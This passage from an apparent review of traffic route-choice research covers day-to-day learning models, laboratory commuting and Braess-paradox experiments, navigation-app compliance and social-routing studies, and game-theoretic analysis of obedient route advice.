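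Sun and colleagues describe a comparison in which Zhang applied three models to the Minneapolis–St. Paul road network, which had about 20,000 roads and 600,000 peak-hour travellers. User equilibrium underestimated traffic on the most congested roads. A model in which drivers stop searching for routes when the effort outweighs the expected gain did slightly better than both user equilibrium and stochastic user equilibrium. The comparison did not include tolerance.

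A more direct test is to ask drivers how long they think each route takes. Those who misjudge times should say that their own route is the fastest, while tolerant drivers should be able to name a faster one. Researchers could also tell drivers the true times, which should lead those who were mistaken about the fastest route to switch but gives tolerant drivers no new reason to do so.

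## Habit, learning and whether drivers reach equilibrium

Commuters make the same trip hundreds of times a year, so they can correct a bad choice of route the next day. One defence of Wardrop's model is therefore that drivers don't have to calculate an equilibrium if repetition leads them to it. This works only if the equilibrium is stable, meaning that drivers who start from some other pattern end up there. Otherwise, as Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten warned in a passage that Li and colleagues quote, the equilibrium "would be just an extreme state of rare occurrence".

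### From one day to the next

Day-to-day models follow traffic through a series of otherwise identical mornings. A version that Horowitz analysed for two roads in 1984 repeats four steps.

1. Yesterday's traffic produced a travel time $c_k$ on each route $k$.
2. Drivers update their estimate $s_k$ of that time. They give yesterday's time a weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1, and their old estimate the remaining weight, so the new estimate is $(1-\eta)\,s_k + \eta\,c_k$.
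3. They choose routes by the logit formula with sensitivity $\theta$, using their estimates in place of the actual times.
4. Their choices produce new traffic and new travel times, and the next morning begins.

Cantarella and Cascetta later added inertia. Only a share $\alpha$ of drivers considers changing route on a given day, and the rest repeat the previous day's choice out of habit.

If this process settles, drivers' estimates match actual travel times, so the result is a stochastic user equilibrium. Whether it settles depends on how strongly drivers react. Suppose two identical roads each take $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses them, $\theta$ is 10 per hour, and drivers remember only yesterday ($\eta = 1$). On day 1, 60% of drivers take road A, so it takes 36 minutes and road B takes 24. The table shows the share of traffic on road A.

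| Day | Everyone reconsiders | Half reconsider | A fifth reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 12% | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 65% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 35% | 50% |
| 5 | 100% | 65% | 50% |

When everyone reconsiders, 88% of drivers respond to the 12-minute difference by taking road B, which becomes so slow that almost all drivers take road A the next day. From then on, they all crowd onto one road or the other each morning and spend an hour on a trip that would take 30 minutes at equilibrium. When half reconsider, the share of drivers on each road swings between 35% and 65% indefinitely. When a fifth reconsider, traffic is nearly balanced by the second day.

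Near the even split, each day multiplies any imbalance by $1 - \alpha(1 + \theta/2)$. The imbalance dies out only if $\alpha$ is below $4/(2+\theta)$, which is one third in this example. A longer memory has the same effect as inertia. If everyone reconsiders daily, the same limit applies to the weight $\eta$ on yesterday's time.

The limit falls towards zero as $\theta$ grows, so drivers who judge times more accurately need more inertia to avoid oscillation. This is a problem for the defence of Wardrop's model, because stochastic user equilibrium approaches user equilibrium only as drivers' errors vanish, and no fixed amount of inertia or memory is enough to keep the process stable as that happens.

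### Adding up experience instead of averaging it

Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing the second step. In their cumulative logit model, drivers don't average past travel times but add them up, so each route has a score that grows by $\eta\,c_k$ every day:

$$s_k \;\leftarrow\; s_k + \eta\,c_k .$$

Drivers then apply the logit formula to the scores and favour routes with low scores. This seemingly minor change moves the resting point from stochastic user equilibrium to user equilibrium.

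With averaging, two routes that take equally long end up with equal estimates and therefore equal traffic, so an uneven split can last only if their travel times differ. With adding, the gap between two routes' scores keeps changing while their travel times differ, so traffic can settle only when all used routes take equally long, which is Wardrop's condition. The gap accumulated by then remains and keeps the split uneven. If one route stays slower permanently, the gap between its score and the others grows without limit and its traffic falls toward zero.

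In an example from Li and colleagues, three units of traffic are split among three roads with travel times of $x$, $1+x$ and $2.25+x$, where $x$ is the traffic on that road. At user equilibrium, two thirds of drivers take the first road, one third take the second and nobody takes the third. With $\theta = 0.25$, $\eta = 1$ and no initial preferences, the cumulative model reaches this split in about 12 days. Ordinary logit learning with the same sensitivity would instead settle at about 41%, 33% and 26%.

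Li and colleagues prove that their model converges to user equilibrium from any starting point if travel times respond smoothly to traffic and either of these conditions holds:

- The weight $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the daily weights add up to infinity. A weight of $1/t$ on day $t$ qualifies, but $1/t^2$ does not. If drivers stop learning too soon, the scores stay close enough together for even the worst route to keep some traffic.
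- The weight is constant and below $1/(2\theta L)$, where $L$ measures how steeply route times respond to changes in traffic.

Strong reactions can still prevent convergence. On a small network with four routes and $\eta = 1$, the model converged within 30 days when $\theta$ was 1 but did not converge when it was 2.5. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) analysed such cases in *The route to chaos in routing games*. Their drivers follow multiplicative weights update, a rule from computer science that is equivalent to the cumulative model with a constant weight. If demand on two roads is high enough, differences in travel time become so large that drivers overreact. Traffic then alternates between two splits if the roads are identical, and eventually becomes chaotic if they are unequal. The limit that guarantees convergence is cautious, however. In the example with two identical roads,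 it requires $\theta\eta$ to be below 0.5 per hour, but traffic settles for any value below 4.

The claim that these drivers are boundedly rational is harder to accept. Li and colleagues make it because the drivers keep trying inferior routes. But a sum over $t$ days is $t$ times the average, so with $\eta = 1$ the drivers behave exactly like drivers who average their experience and become more sensitive to differences between routes every day, without limit. Eventually, a lasting difference of one second would decide almost everyone's route. Li and colleagues point out this equivalence and concede that the averaging version has no reasonable behavioural explanation. Their proof shows that drivers can make imperfect choices on the way to user equilibrium, but they still need a perfect and unlimited memory.

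The model also assumes that drivers know the travel times of routes they did not take. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, drop this assumption. Their travellers observe only the roads they drive on, and must give up time today to find out whether another route is faster. Patient travellers with many trips ahead have good reason to explore, and Fudenberg and He prove that traffic approaches user equilibrium as travellers become more patient and long-lived. This result assumes that travellers weigh the benefits of exploring without error. Less patient travellers can stay on a slower route permanently, even if they follow the best possible strategy.

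### Commuting in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people learn in roughly these ways. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With $n$ drivers on a road, the travel time was $6 + 2n$ for the main road and $12 + 3n$ for the side road. A student's score in each round was 40 minus the travel time, and the researchers converted the scores into money at the end. At equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 the side road, and every trip takes 30.

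Over 12 sessions, the number of drivers on the side road averaged almost exactly 6. The average was 5.98 when participants learned only their own travel time and 6.06 when they also learned the time on the other road. But the number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9. With two extra drivers on the side road, the trip takes 36 there and 26 on the main road, so an ordinary fluctuation made the two travel times differ by a third of the equilibrium travel time. Given how travel times depend on traffic in this experiment, fluctuations of that size add about 3% to total travel time.

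Between four and five of the 18 participants changed roads in a typical round, and those who changed more often tended to earn less. Selten and colleagues classed 44% of participants as direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a slow trip. Another 14% did the opposite, apparently because they expected a fast road to attract a crowd. These contrary responders help prevent the oscillation in the table above because they move against everyone else.

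Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023) measured inertia directly in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*. They ran eight scenarios with 312 students in groups of 16 or 24, mostly for 75 to 110 rounds. Average traffic again came close to equilibrium in nearly every case. When two identical roads had taken equally long, about 32% of participants switched in the next round. Perfectly rational drivers would have no reason to switch, while the logit model without inertia predicts 50%. Qi and colleagues therefore use a model in which some drivers stay put regardless and the rest choose by a logit rule. They acknowledge that staying put is not necessarily habit, because a driver may stay in the hope that others will leave.

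Inertia also differed between roads. In a scenario where equilibrium puts 11 drivers on one road and 5 on the other, about 17% of drivers on the busier road switched after both roads took the same time, compared with 33% on the quieter one. Unequal inertia changes where traffic settles, because a road that drivers are reluctant to leave ends up with more traffic than their time estimates alone would give it. Equal inertia on all roads affects only whether and how fast traffic settles.

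The newest experiment suggests that people react less uniformly than simple learning models assume. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used two identical roads that each take 60 minutes when traffic is balanced. Simulated logit learners given yesterday's times for both roads switched in such large numbers that, on average, about 94% of them were on the same road. Groups of 20 people given the same reports stayed near balance over 40 rounds. The simulated drivers' reactions depend on settings the researchers chose, so the comparison is evidence against that particular model, not against logit learning in general.

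### Learning the way into Braess's paradox

On two parallel roads, equilibrium is close to the system optimum, so participants lose almost nothing by reaching it. Braess's network is a harder test of whether drivers reach equilibrium, because learning to play it makes everyone worse off.

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested a version of the Braess paradox for 18 drivers in which each trip cost 300 at equilibrium without the extra link and 360 with it. Participants played 40 rounds on each network. They slowly converged on the link even though their earnings fell sharply, and the order in which they played the networks made no difference.

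Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, repeated the test on a larger network with 180 students in ten groups of 18. The groups played 60 rounds with two free links open and six routes available, then 60 rounds with the links closed and four routes available. In each round, a student earned 290 minus the cost of the trip, which at equilibrium comes to 50 with the links and 100 without them.

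With the links closed, average traffic was near equilibrium from the first few rounds. With the links open, everyone should eventually use one of the two routes that contain a link. In the last ten rounds, about 88% did so in groups that saw everybody's choices, and about 83% in groups that saw only the traffic on their own route. Average earnings fell from 62 and 67, respectively, in the first ten rounds to 54 and 55 in the last ten. After 60 rounds, participants were therefore close to the equilibrium that produces the paradox, but had not fully reached it.

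In very small groups, repetition can lead drivers away from user equilibrium. *How individuals learn to take turns* reports 24 experiments with two drivers and a fast road that pays well only when the other driver stays off it. If both take it every time, as in the equilibrium of a single round, each earns nothing. If they take turns, each alternately earns 300 and loses 100, an average gain of 100 per round. Of the 24 pairs, 17 learned to alternate. Commuters in a city can't do this because they can't recognise or repay each other's favours.

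### Steady averages, restless drivers

Average traffic can match the equilibrium while individuals never settle. In Qi and colleagues' scenario with 11 and 5 drivers on the two roads at equilibrium, the measured switching rates imply that about 1.9 drivers leave the busier road each round and about 1.7 leave the quieter one. These flows nearly cancel out, so the average number of drivers on each road stays close to equilibrium. The numbers still fluctuated from round to round, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 drivers. In one typical group, Gisches and Rapoport found one participant who never changed route within either network and four who changed in almost every round. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which at least six of 15 people substantially changed their pattern of choices over 160 rounds.

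This kind of restlessness is harmful only when it makes traffic on each road fluctuate, and averages over time hide the harm. Chotibut and colleagues prove that even when traffic in their model is chaotic, its long-run average is exactly the equilibrium. With two roads, the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers of drivers on them changes each day in proportion to how far traffic is from equilibrium. If the ratio stays within bounds, these changes must average out to zero over time, so average traffic must match the equilibrium. Travel times can still be far longer than at equilibrium. In the first column of the table above, road A carries half the traffic on average, as it would at equilibrium, but every trip takes twice as long. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the result to a wider class of learning rules.

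Daily counts would show a planner whether traffic has settled or swings wildly from day to day, but comparing average counts with a forecast would not.

### Whether drivers have enough time to learn

The experiments support part of the defence. Participants in Selten and colleagues' study were not told the travel-time formulas, yet their average choices matched the equilibrium. Drivers evidently don't need to calculate the equilibrium to reach it, at least when they choose among a few routes that never change and get clear feedback after every trip.

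Drivers on real networks have fewer chances to learn. Participants on Braess's network were still adjusting after sixty rounds, which correspond to about three months of commuting. In that time, roadworks may begin or end, schools may close for the summer, and some drivers will change jobs. Li and colleagues accept that real traffic may never reach a truly stationary state.

Inertia prevents oscillation but makes this problem worse. In the two-road example, if 2% of drivers reconsider each day, a small imbalance halves in just over five days. If only 0.2% reconsider, so that each driver does so about once in two years of commuting, halving the imbalance takes 57 days. A network that changes every few months would then spend much of its time away from equilibrium.

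*Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026) cites several studies which found that traffic patterns vary little from day to day, after allowing for the season, the day of the week and incidents. The paper treats this as a puzzle, because plausible models of how commuters learn when to leave home tend to be unstable. Steady traffic is evidence that drivers don't overreact strongly, but not that they have found the fastest routes. Drivers who stopped looking years ago would also produce steady traffic, and it could settle into any pattern within their tolerance for slower routes. How traffic responds to a change is a stronger test, and traffic on the reopened Minneapolis bridge stayed well below its old level.

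## How often drivers follow navigation advice

A navigation app can show a commuter in seconds a faster route that may take months to find by trial and error. The app changes traffic only if drivers turn it on, receive a route they would not have taken anyway, and take it. Researchers have measured how often drivers use navigation and how often they follow its advice, but they rarely know which route a driver would have taken otherwise.

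### Following advice and being moved by it

Suppose 100 drivers make the same journey. Sixty use a navigation app, and 45 of those take the recommended route, but 30 of the 45 would have taken it without the app. The usage share, which is the share of trips on which the driver receives advice, is 60%. The compliance rate, which is the share of advised drivers who take the recommended route, is 45 out of 60, or 75%. Multiplying the two gives the steered share, which is the share of all drivers who receive advice and take the recommended route. The steered share is 45%, although the advice changed the route of only 15 drivers.

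Now suppose the app recommends a route that none of its 60 users would otherwise have taken, and half of them take it. Compliance is only 50%, but the advice has changed the routes of 30 drivers. These users are as willing to change their plans as those in the first example, where 30 users received a route that differed from their own plan and 15 took it. Compliance was higher in the first example only because the app often recommended routes that drivers already intended to take.

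*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models a planner who estimates compliance from traffic counts. In the basic version, travellers who reject a recommendation take a default route, the one that is fastest on empty roads, so the planner learns about compliance only from recommendations that differ from the default. On real roads, the default is usually unknown. Liu (2022), in *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter's Route Choice Habitual Behavior*, concedes that the paper's compliance rates are too high because some participants would have chosen the recommended route anyway.

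### What counts as taking the route

Measured compliance also depends on how closely a trip must match the recommended route to count as following it. If a driver follows each instruction with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance of following all of them is 77% on a trip with five instructions and 36% on a trip with 20. Requiring a perfect match therefore makes drivers on long trips look less compliant, even if they behave the same way at every junction.

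A 2015 trial in Amsterdam used a looser definition of compliance. Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel*, identified the network's main decision points, where drivers have to choose between routes. They called a trip fully compliant if the driver never left the recommended route, and substantially compliant if the driver left it but still passed the same decision points. Drivers complied fully on 22% of trips to concerts and other large events and substantially on another 25%, so the compliance rate is 22% or 47%, depending on whether substantial compliance is counted.

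Samson and Sumi interviewed 17 drivers, found that they preferred familiar roads, and recorded 65 of their trips. Drivers followed the app's first recommendation throughout on only 12 trips (18%). On another 25, they deviated once, near the start or end, often while looking for parking. Counting those trips as compliant raises the rate to 57%. This looser measure is more useful for predicting traffic, because detours to find parking hardly affect the main roads.

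### How much drivers use navigation

For *The use of navigation systems in naturalistic driving* (2016), Knapper, van Nes and colleagues lent 21 drivers cars with cameras and a portable navigation device for about a month each. The drivers had navigation switched on for 300 of 1,306 trips, or 23%. They used it on about 38% of the journeys they made only once during the study and 12% of those they repeated. They used it on about 33% of trips longer than five kilometres and 5% of shorter ones.

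The overall figure is probably too high for ordinary drivers at the time, because the researchers recruited only people who used navigation at least once a week and counted every trip with the device on, even if the driver had not entered a destination. However, phone apps may have raised usage since then.

A study in Atlanta produced much higher figures, but they are shares of people, whereas Knapper and colleagues measured shares of trips. Researchers interviewed 237 drivers about navigation apps and collected location histories from 27, covering periods before and after a motorway bridge closed in 2017. *How Do Drivers Change Their Routes When Using Navigation Apps?*, the University of Florida's summary of the project, reports that 46% of respondents used apps for regular commutes and 78% for first-time trips. Someone who opens an app for one commute in ten may count as a user in an interview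 but adds little to the share of trips.

Drivers may run a navigation app without wanting directions. One driver in Samson and Sumi's study usually ignored Waze on the way to work but left it on, hoping it would learn the usual route. Another kept it on for traffic reports.

### How often they take the recommended route

The highest recorded rates come from Seoul. In *The Analysis of Drivers' Compliance Rate in Car Navigation Systems*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2010) analysed about 26,000 route requests to the Korean navigation service Tmap on a Wednesday and a Sunday in December 2009. Compliance averaged 68% in the Wednesday peak, 73% at other times that day, and 69% on the Sunday. It was at least 75% on trips of up to ten kilometres, and between 65% and 70% on longer ones.

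Lee and colleagues had expected drivers to deviate more on short trips, because earlier research suggested that these drivers know the area and do so. They attribute the greater deviation on long trips to the difficult approaches to main roads and bridges that long-distance commuters face. Longer trips also have more junctions at which to deviate, which could explain the pattern too. Lee and colleagues do not explain how closely a route had to match the recommendation, so their rates are hard to compare with those from other cities.

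In Amsterdam, nearly 20,000 people used the trial's app, Superroute, at least once. Wilmink and colleagues could determine compliance for 15,577 everyday trips between January and October 2015. Drivers followed the advice fully on about a fifth of these trips, and at least substantially on about half. *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* (Djukic, Wilmink and colleagues, 2016) also reports compliance of around 50% in the trial.

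That figure comes from only about 7% of trips, which were not typical of how people used the app. On 88% of trips, people used the app only to plan before leaving, so the researchers could not tell whether they followed its route. The researchers could assess about 60% of the remaining trips. The app also let drivers choose from up to three routes before it gave directions, so drivers who deviated were often leaving a route they had picked themselves.

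Both sets of records are more than ten years old. The Atlanta interviews are more recent and suggest higher compliance, but they rely on drivers' own accounts. Of the app users, 25% said they followed the suggested route on every trip, and another 46% on 80 to 99% of trips. The project's summary does not give a compliance rate from the location histories to check these answers against.

The Amsterdam questionnaires come closest to measuring how many drivers changed route because of the advice. Among people who used the app to drive to events, 61% said they had complied with its advice and another 26% said they had partly complied. But only 28% said they had chosen a different route because of the app, while 49% said they had not and the rest did not know. Among frequent users on everyday trips, 41% said the app usually led them to take a different route from the one they had planned. People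 may misremember their plans, but the answers about events show that many more drivers can comply with advice than change route because of it.

### Why drivers deviate

Samson and Sumi counted 153 deviations on the recorded trips, showed the drivers video clips of them, and asked why they had deviated. Drivers could have several reasons for the same deviation.

- In 94% of deviations, drivers considered the recommended route impractical or not sensible. Some refused to pay for a toll road when there was no congestion to avoid, and others rejected a roundabout route because they could simply make a U-turn.
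- In 34%, the road did not match the app's information. Drivers found a street closed, a gated community in the way, or a jam on the road they were supposed to turn into.
- In 27%, they thought the road unsuitable because it was narrow, badly lit or full of pedestrians.

The largest category is too broad to explain much, but it shows that most deviations were deliberate. Others were mistakes, such as missing a turn because the instruction came late or several corners were close together. A low compliance rate can therefore reflect poor instructions as well as unwilling drivers.

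Drivers who deviated did not always lose time. One rejected a detour that was almost twice as long as the usual route and arrived in about 15 minutes instead of the estimated 19. The app had apparently mistaken a long wait at a traffic light for heavy congestion. On trips with a single deviation, the average loss compared with the estimated time of the recommended route was only eight seconds. The average loss was about 15 minutes on the eight trips with the most deviations, but heavy traffic could have caused both the delay and the deviations.

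Many drivers also want a minimum saving before they change route, much like the tolerance in models of bounded rationality. In the Atlanta study, this minimum was three to five minutes. One of Samson and Sumi's drivers would ignore a saving of two to five minutes but accept an unfamiliar route that saved ten. *Assessing the Impacts of Real-Time GPS Navigation Applications on Trip Routing* (2024) surveyed commuters in Broward County, Florida, and found that most would consider a new route when a one-hour trip was running 15 to 30 minutes late. Because that threshold measures delay, it is weaker evidence of how much time an alternative must save.

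In the Seoul logs, drivers on the weekday deviated most frequently near the start of the trip, often because they preferred a different way onto the main road. At the weekend, drivers deviated more frequently near the destination, where some missed a motorway exit or looked for a landmark in the wrong place. Local knowledge probably explains many of the weekday deviations, and unfamiliarity with the area probably explains many of the weekend ones.

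Habit is harder to identify from recorded trips, because a driver may have good reasons for always taking the same road. Liu tested for it in a computer simulation in which 57 car commuters, 53 of whom provided usable data, chose among three routes to work for 50 rounds. In rounds 11 to 30, when they had no traffic information, 22 participants chose the same route in more than 16 of the 20 rounds.

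In the last 20 rounds, participants could click a button before leaving to see the predicted travel time on each route. Only two participants still chose one route more than 16 times. When the information first appeared, participants with a habit took longer to decide, which suggests they had stopped choosing automatically. But their decisions became faster again, and most groups looked up the predictions less often in the last ten rounds. A trial of only a few days could therefore overestimate the lasting effect of advice.

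In those last ten rounds, participants on two of the routes also saw predicted times at a fork along the way, as if on a roadside sign. They followed this en-route information less often than the information they looked up before leaving, though the difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$). Liu concludes that information has more influence when drivers seek it out. But everybody who reached the fork saw the sign, while the pre-trip rate included only participants who clicked the button, and these were probably the ones most open to changing route.

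### Advice to take a slower route for others

In surveys, laboratory experiments and road tests, researchers have studied how drivers respond to system-optimal advice by offering them slower routes that benefit others. They call taking such a route "social routing".

In a controlled experiment, drivers followed advice less often when the detour took longer. *Achieving social routing via navigation apps* (Vosough and Roncoli, 2024) describes the experiment, by Ringhand and Vollrath, in which drivers could wait at a traffic light or follow advice to avoid it. Compliance was only 60% even when the alternative took no longer than the main route, and it fell to 20% when the alternative added as much time as the full red light.

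In *Assessing traveler compliance with the social optimum*, Mariotte and colleagues (2021) offered survey respondents detours that took up to 50% longer than the fastest route. According to Vosough and Roncoli, about 80% of respondents accepted a detour of 10%, which is two minutes on a 20-minute trip. Acceptance then declined almost linearly as detours got longer, and dropped markedly once they exceeded 30%.

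On real roads, the effect is harder to measure. Vosough and Roncoli gave 36 drivers in Helsinki and Amsterdam an app that showed the fastest route next to a slower one that avoided residential streets or school zones. The drivers made 452 route requests between October and December 2021, almost all of them in Helsinki. There, drivers chose the slower route 47% of the time. It took 4.6 minutes longer on average overall and 3.7 minutes longer when they chose it, so the detours they rejected must have averaged about 5.4 minutes. In American data that Vosough and Roncoli cite, compliance with advice to switch routes was 42% when the travel times were close and 39% when they were far apart.

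Van Essen (2018) studied social routing in a doctoral thesis, using a survey and a field experiment with 28 commuters in the Dutch city of Enschede. The size of the detour affected answers in the survey but had no detectable effect in the field, where detours added two to seven minutes. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Of the 13 reasons drivers gave for rejecting a detour, only three were that it took too long. Other reasons included that the usual route was clear that day and that one driver's choice would make no difference. No driver said they didn't want to help, but people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that.

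### Explanations and rewards

Drivers in van Essen's survey were more willing to take the detour when the message explained its purpose than when it only told them which route to take. They were also more willing to take it to relieve congestion than to improve safety or reduce emissions. In the field, van Essen compared a plain recommendation with a message that explained how the detour would help, and found no significant difference.

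In *Motivational Techniques that Aid Drivers to Choose Unselfish Routes*, Samson (2020) used a mock navigation app to test explanations for suggesting a slower route. Drivers were most likely to choose the slower route from home to work when the screen described its overall benefit and listed familiar roads along it. The list of roads addresses unfamiliarity with the route, a reason for rejecting advice that is unrelated to selfishness.

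Vosough and Roncoli asked 66 people how much longer than 20 minutes they would drive to make the city more liveable, for example by avoiding residential areas. The table shows the largest detour respondents said they would accept, except for the few who would not accept any.

| Message | Up to 2 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the slower route | 50% | 42% | 6% |
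| Benefits, and 50% of other drivers comply | 36% | 53% | 8% |
| Benefits, and 90% of other drivers comply | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Benefits, and points worth €2 | 20% | 48% | 30% |
| Benefits, and €1 in cash | 15% | 50% | 33% |

Nearly everyone was willing to take a detour even without a reward, but a reward greatly increased how long a detour they would accept. One euro in cash worked about as well as points worth two euros. Telling people that 90% of other drivers complied also helped, but telling them 50% or 70% made no significant difference.

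These are questionnaire answers, and the app that Vosough and Roncoli tested on the road offered no rewards. Laboratory experiments also suggest that rewards increase compliance. Klein and Ben-Elia (2018), in *Emergence of cooperative route-choice*, found higher compliance with rewards than with nudges, which steer people by how they present the options. Djavadian, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical evaluation of drivers' route choice behavioral responses to social navigation*, tested 25 drivers in a virtual road network and offered some of them points that unlocked features of a navigation app. Drivers complied more when they had good information and a good reward, but compliance was still only 21 to 28%, depending on the message. Those who knew the network tended to keep their usual route unless it was heavily congested.

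### What drivers say and what they do

In both field experiments, drivers were less willing to take a slower route than surveys suggested.

| Purpose of the detour | Said they would take it | Took it |
|---|---|---|
| Relieving congestion, Enschede | 57% | 31% |
| More liveable city, Helsinki and Amsterdam | 98% | 57% |
| Safer city, Helsinki and Amsterdam | 98% | 60% |

For Helsinki and Amsterdam, the last column includes only detours that added at most 10% to the trip, so the figures already account for detour length. Over all detours, compliance was 47% in Helsinki and 62% in Amsterdam, but the Amsterdam figure is based on only eight drivers and 29 requests. The question also made it easy for drivers to appear willing, because anyone who would accept even a two-minute detour counted as complying.

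The Florida survey found a similar gap for ordinary advice. Its respondents were likely to change route 20 to 39% of the time, while the researchers used a model to estimate the actual rate at between 1 and 20%. But surveys don't always overestimate compliance. Vosough and Roncoli cite a study by Ardeshiri and colleagues in which people were more likely to follow a roadside sign in a driving simulator than in a questionnaire. One possible reason is that even simulated congestion feels worse than congestion described in a questionnaire.

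Stated intentions are more informative when researchers ask about a driver's own commute. At least a month before the Enschede experiment, van Essen asked 22 of the participants whether they would take a particular detour on their way to work, and 41% said yes. Those who said yes later took the detour 56% of the time when the app recommended it, compared with 17% for those who said no. The answers identified the more willing drivers but did not predict individual trips well.

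The Enschede experiment also gives a rough idea of how many trips the advice changed. The app recommended the detour on two working days a week and each driver's usual route on the other three. Drivers followed 88% of the recommendations to take their usual route and 31% of those to take the detour. Overall compliance was about 63%, but most of it was with advice to take the usual route.

On the days when the app recommended the usual route, at most 12% of trips used the detour. Recommending the detour therefore raised its share of trips by at least 19 percentage points. The true effect could be smaller if recommending the usual route discouraged some drivers from taking the detour. The estimate also rests on only 25 drivers and 116 detour recommendations. These drivers had volunteered, and they saw no improvement in traffic in return, because nobody outside the experiment had changed route.

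## Which recommendations a self-interested driver would follow

When an app recommended a slower route to commuters in Enschede, they took it about three times in ten. Advice would work better if following it were in each driver's own interest. Game theorists have worked out which recommendations meet this condition, assuming each driver cares only about the length of their own trip. The answer depends largely on whether the adviser knows something the drivers don't.

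### Correlated equilibrium and the obedience constraint

The underlying idea is correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator picks a combination of actions at random, from a distribution that everybody knows, and privately tells each player their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by doing something else while the others follow their recommendations. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red expects the cross traffic to have green, so stopping is the best choice even if nobody enforces it.

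To apply the idea to routes, suppose the roads can be in several states $\omega$, such as clear or blocked, with probabilities $p(\omega)$. In each state, the adviser recommends route $r$ to a share $x_r(\omega)$ of the drivers, chosen at random. Let $\ell_r(\omega)$ be the time that route $r$ takes in that state if everyone obeys. The obedience constraint requires, for every route $r$ and every alternative $q$, that

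$$\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,x_r(\omega)\,\big(\ell_r(\omega)-\ell_q(\omega)\big)\le 0.$$

The weights $p(\omega)\,x_r(\omega)$ come from Bayes' rule. A driver who receives recommendation $r$ learns something about the roads, because the adviser recommends $r$ more often in some states than in others. Dividing the sum by the total weight gives the extra time the driver expects to spend by taking $r$ instead of $q$, given the recommendation.

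An adviser could send other messages, such as "delays likely on the bridge". Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, prove that this gives the adviser no additional power over perfectly rational drivers. The adviser can replace each message with the route the driver would choose after reading it. The driver then knows less, but the route was the best choice after every message that led to it, so it is still the best choice on average. Game theorists call this the revelation principle.

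### No room for improvement when drivers know the roads

If there is only one state and each driver is a tiny part of the traffic, advice that self-interested drivers would follow can't improve on user equilibrium. In Pigou's network, for example, drivers who know the travel times would refuse to take the road with the constant travel time.

An adviser might try to create uncertainty by varying the recommendations at random. Suppose two identical roads each take $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses them, and the adviser tosses a coin each morning to decide which road gets 70% of the drivers. A driver told to take the first road should suspect that it is the crowded one, because 70% of drivers are sent to the crowded road. The driver expects it to take $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$ hours and the other road to take 0.42, and so disobeys. Randomness makes the recommended road look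 worse, because getting a recommendation is evidence that many others got the same one.

*Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021) proves the general result with Beckmann's potential $\Phi$. Let $y$ be the traffic pattern, possibly random, that the advice produces, and let $z$ be a user equilibrium.

1. If the advice is obedient, following it takes no longer on average than always taking any one route. So it also takes no longer than spreading drivers over the routes as in $z$ would take at the travel times that the advice produces.
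2. Because $\Phi$ is convex and its slopes are the travel times, $\Phi(z)-\Phi(y)\ge\sum_P (z_P-y_P)\,\ell_P(y)$.
3. By the first step, the right-hand side is at least zero on average, so $\Phi(z)$ is at least the average of $\Phi(y)$.
4. But $z$ minimises $\Phi$. Every pattern $y$ that the advice produces must therefore minimise it too, which makes each one a user equilibrium with the same travel times as $z$.

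Díaz and colleagues showed in 2009 that advice self-interested drivers would follow cannot lower total travel time on parallel roads. The later proof covers any network in which all drivers experience the same delay on each road. If travel costs differ between drivers, the potential function may not exist or may not be convex, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover large fleets, because their choices noticeably affect traffic.

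The theorem can also fail if a choice gets better as more people make it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when packed. Staying at home costs 1, and going out costs 2 if the bar is empty or full and nothing if it is half full. The average cost is 1 at every equilibrium. A mediator can lower the average to 2/3 by telling everyone to stay at home a third of the time and telling half of them to go to the bar the rest of the time, and nobody gains by disobeying.

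The theorem describes only drivers who already know the travel times, whereas an app also informs drivers who don't. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) object in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* that, taken as a general fact about traffic, the theorem would mean that recommendations can't change anyone's route, although Google Maps and Waze clearly do.

Carissimo and colleagues replace the rational driver with a simple learning program that records how each route turned out after each signal and usually picks the best one so far. Their recommender chooses which signal each learner sees, and in simulations it steers Braess's network to the system optimum. But the recommender can compute in advance how each learner would react to each signal. They present the setup as a thought experiment about self-driving cars, and no adviser knows this much about human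 commuters.

### How uncertainty makes advice useful

Suppose road A always takes an hour. Road B takes $x$ hours when it is clear and $1+x$ hours when it is blocked, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it. Each state has probability 1/2. The adviser sees the state each morning, but the drivers don't.

If all drivers know whether B is blocked, they all take B when it is clear and A when it is blocked, and every trip takes an hour. If none of them know, B takes $x+0.5$ hours on average, so half the drivers take each road and the average trip again takes an hour.

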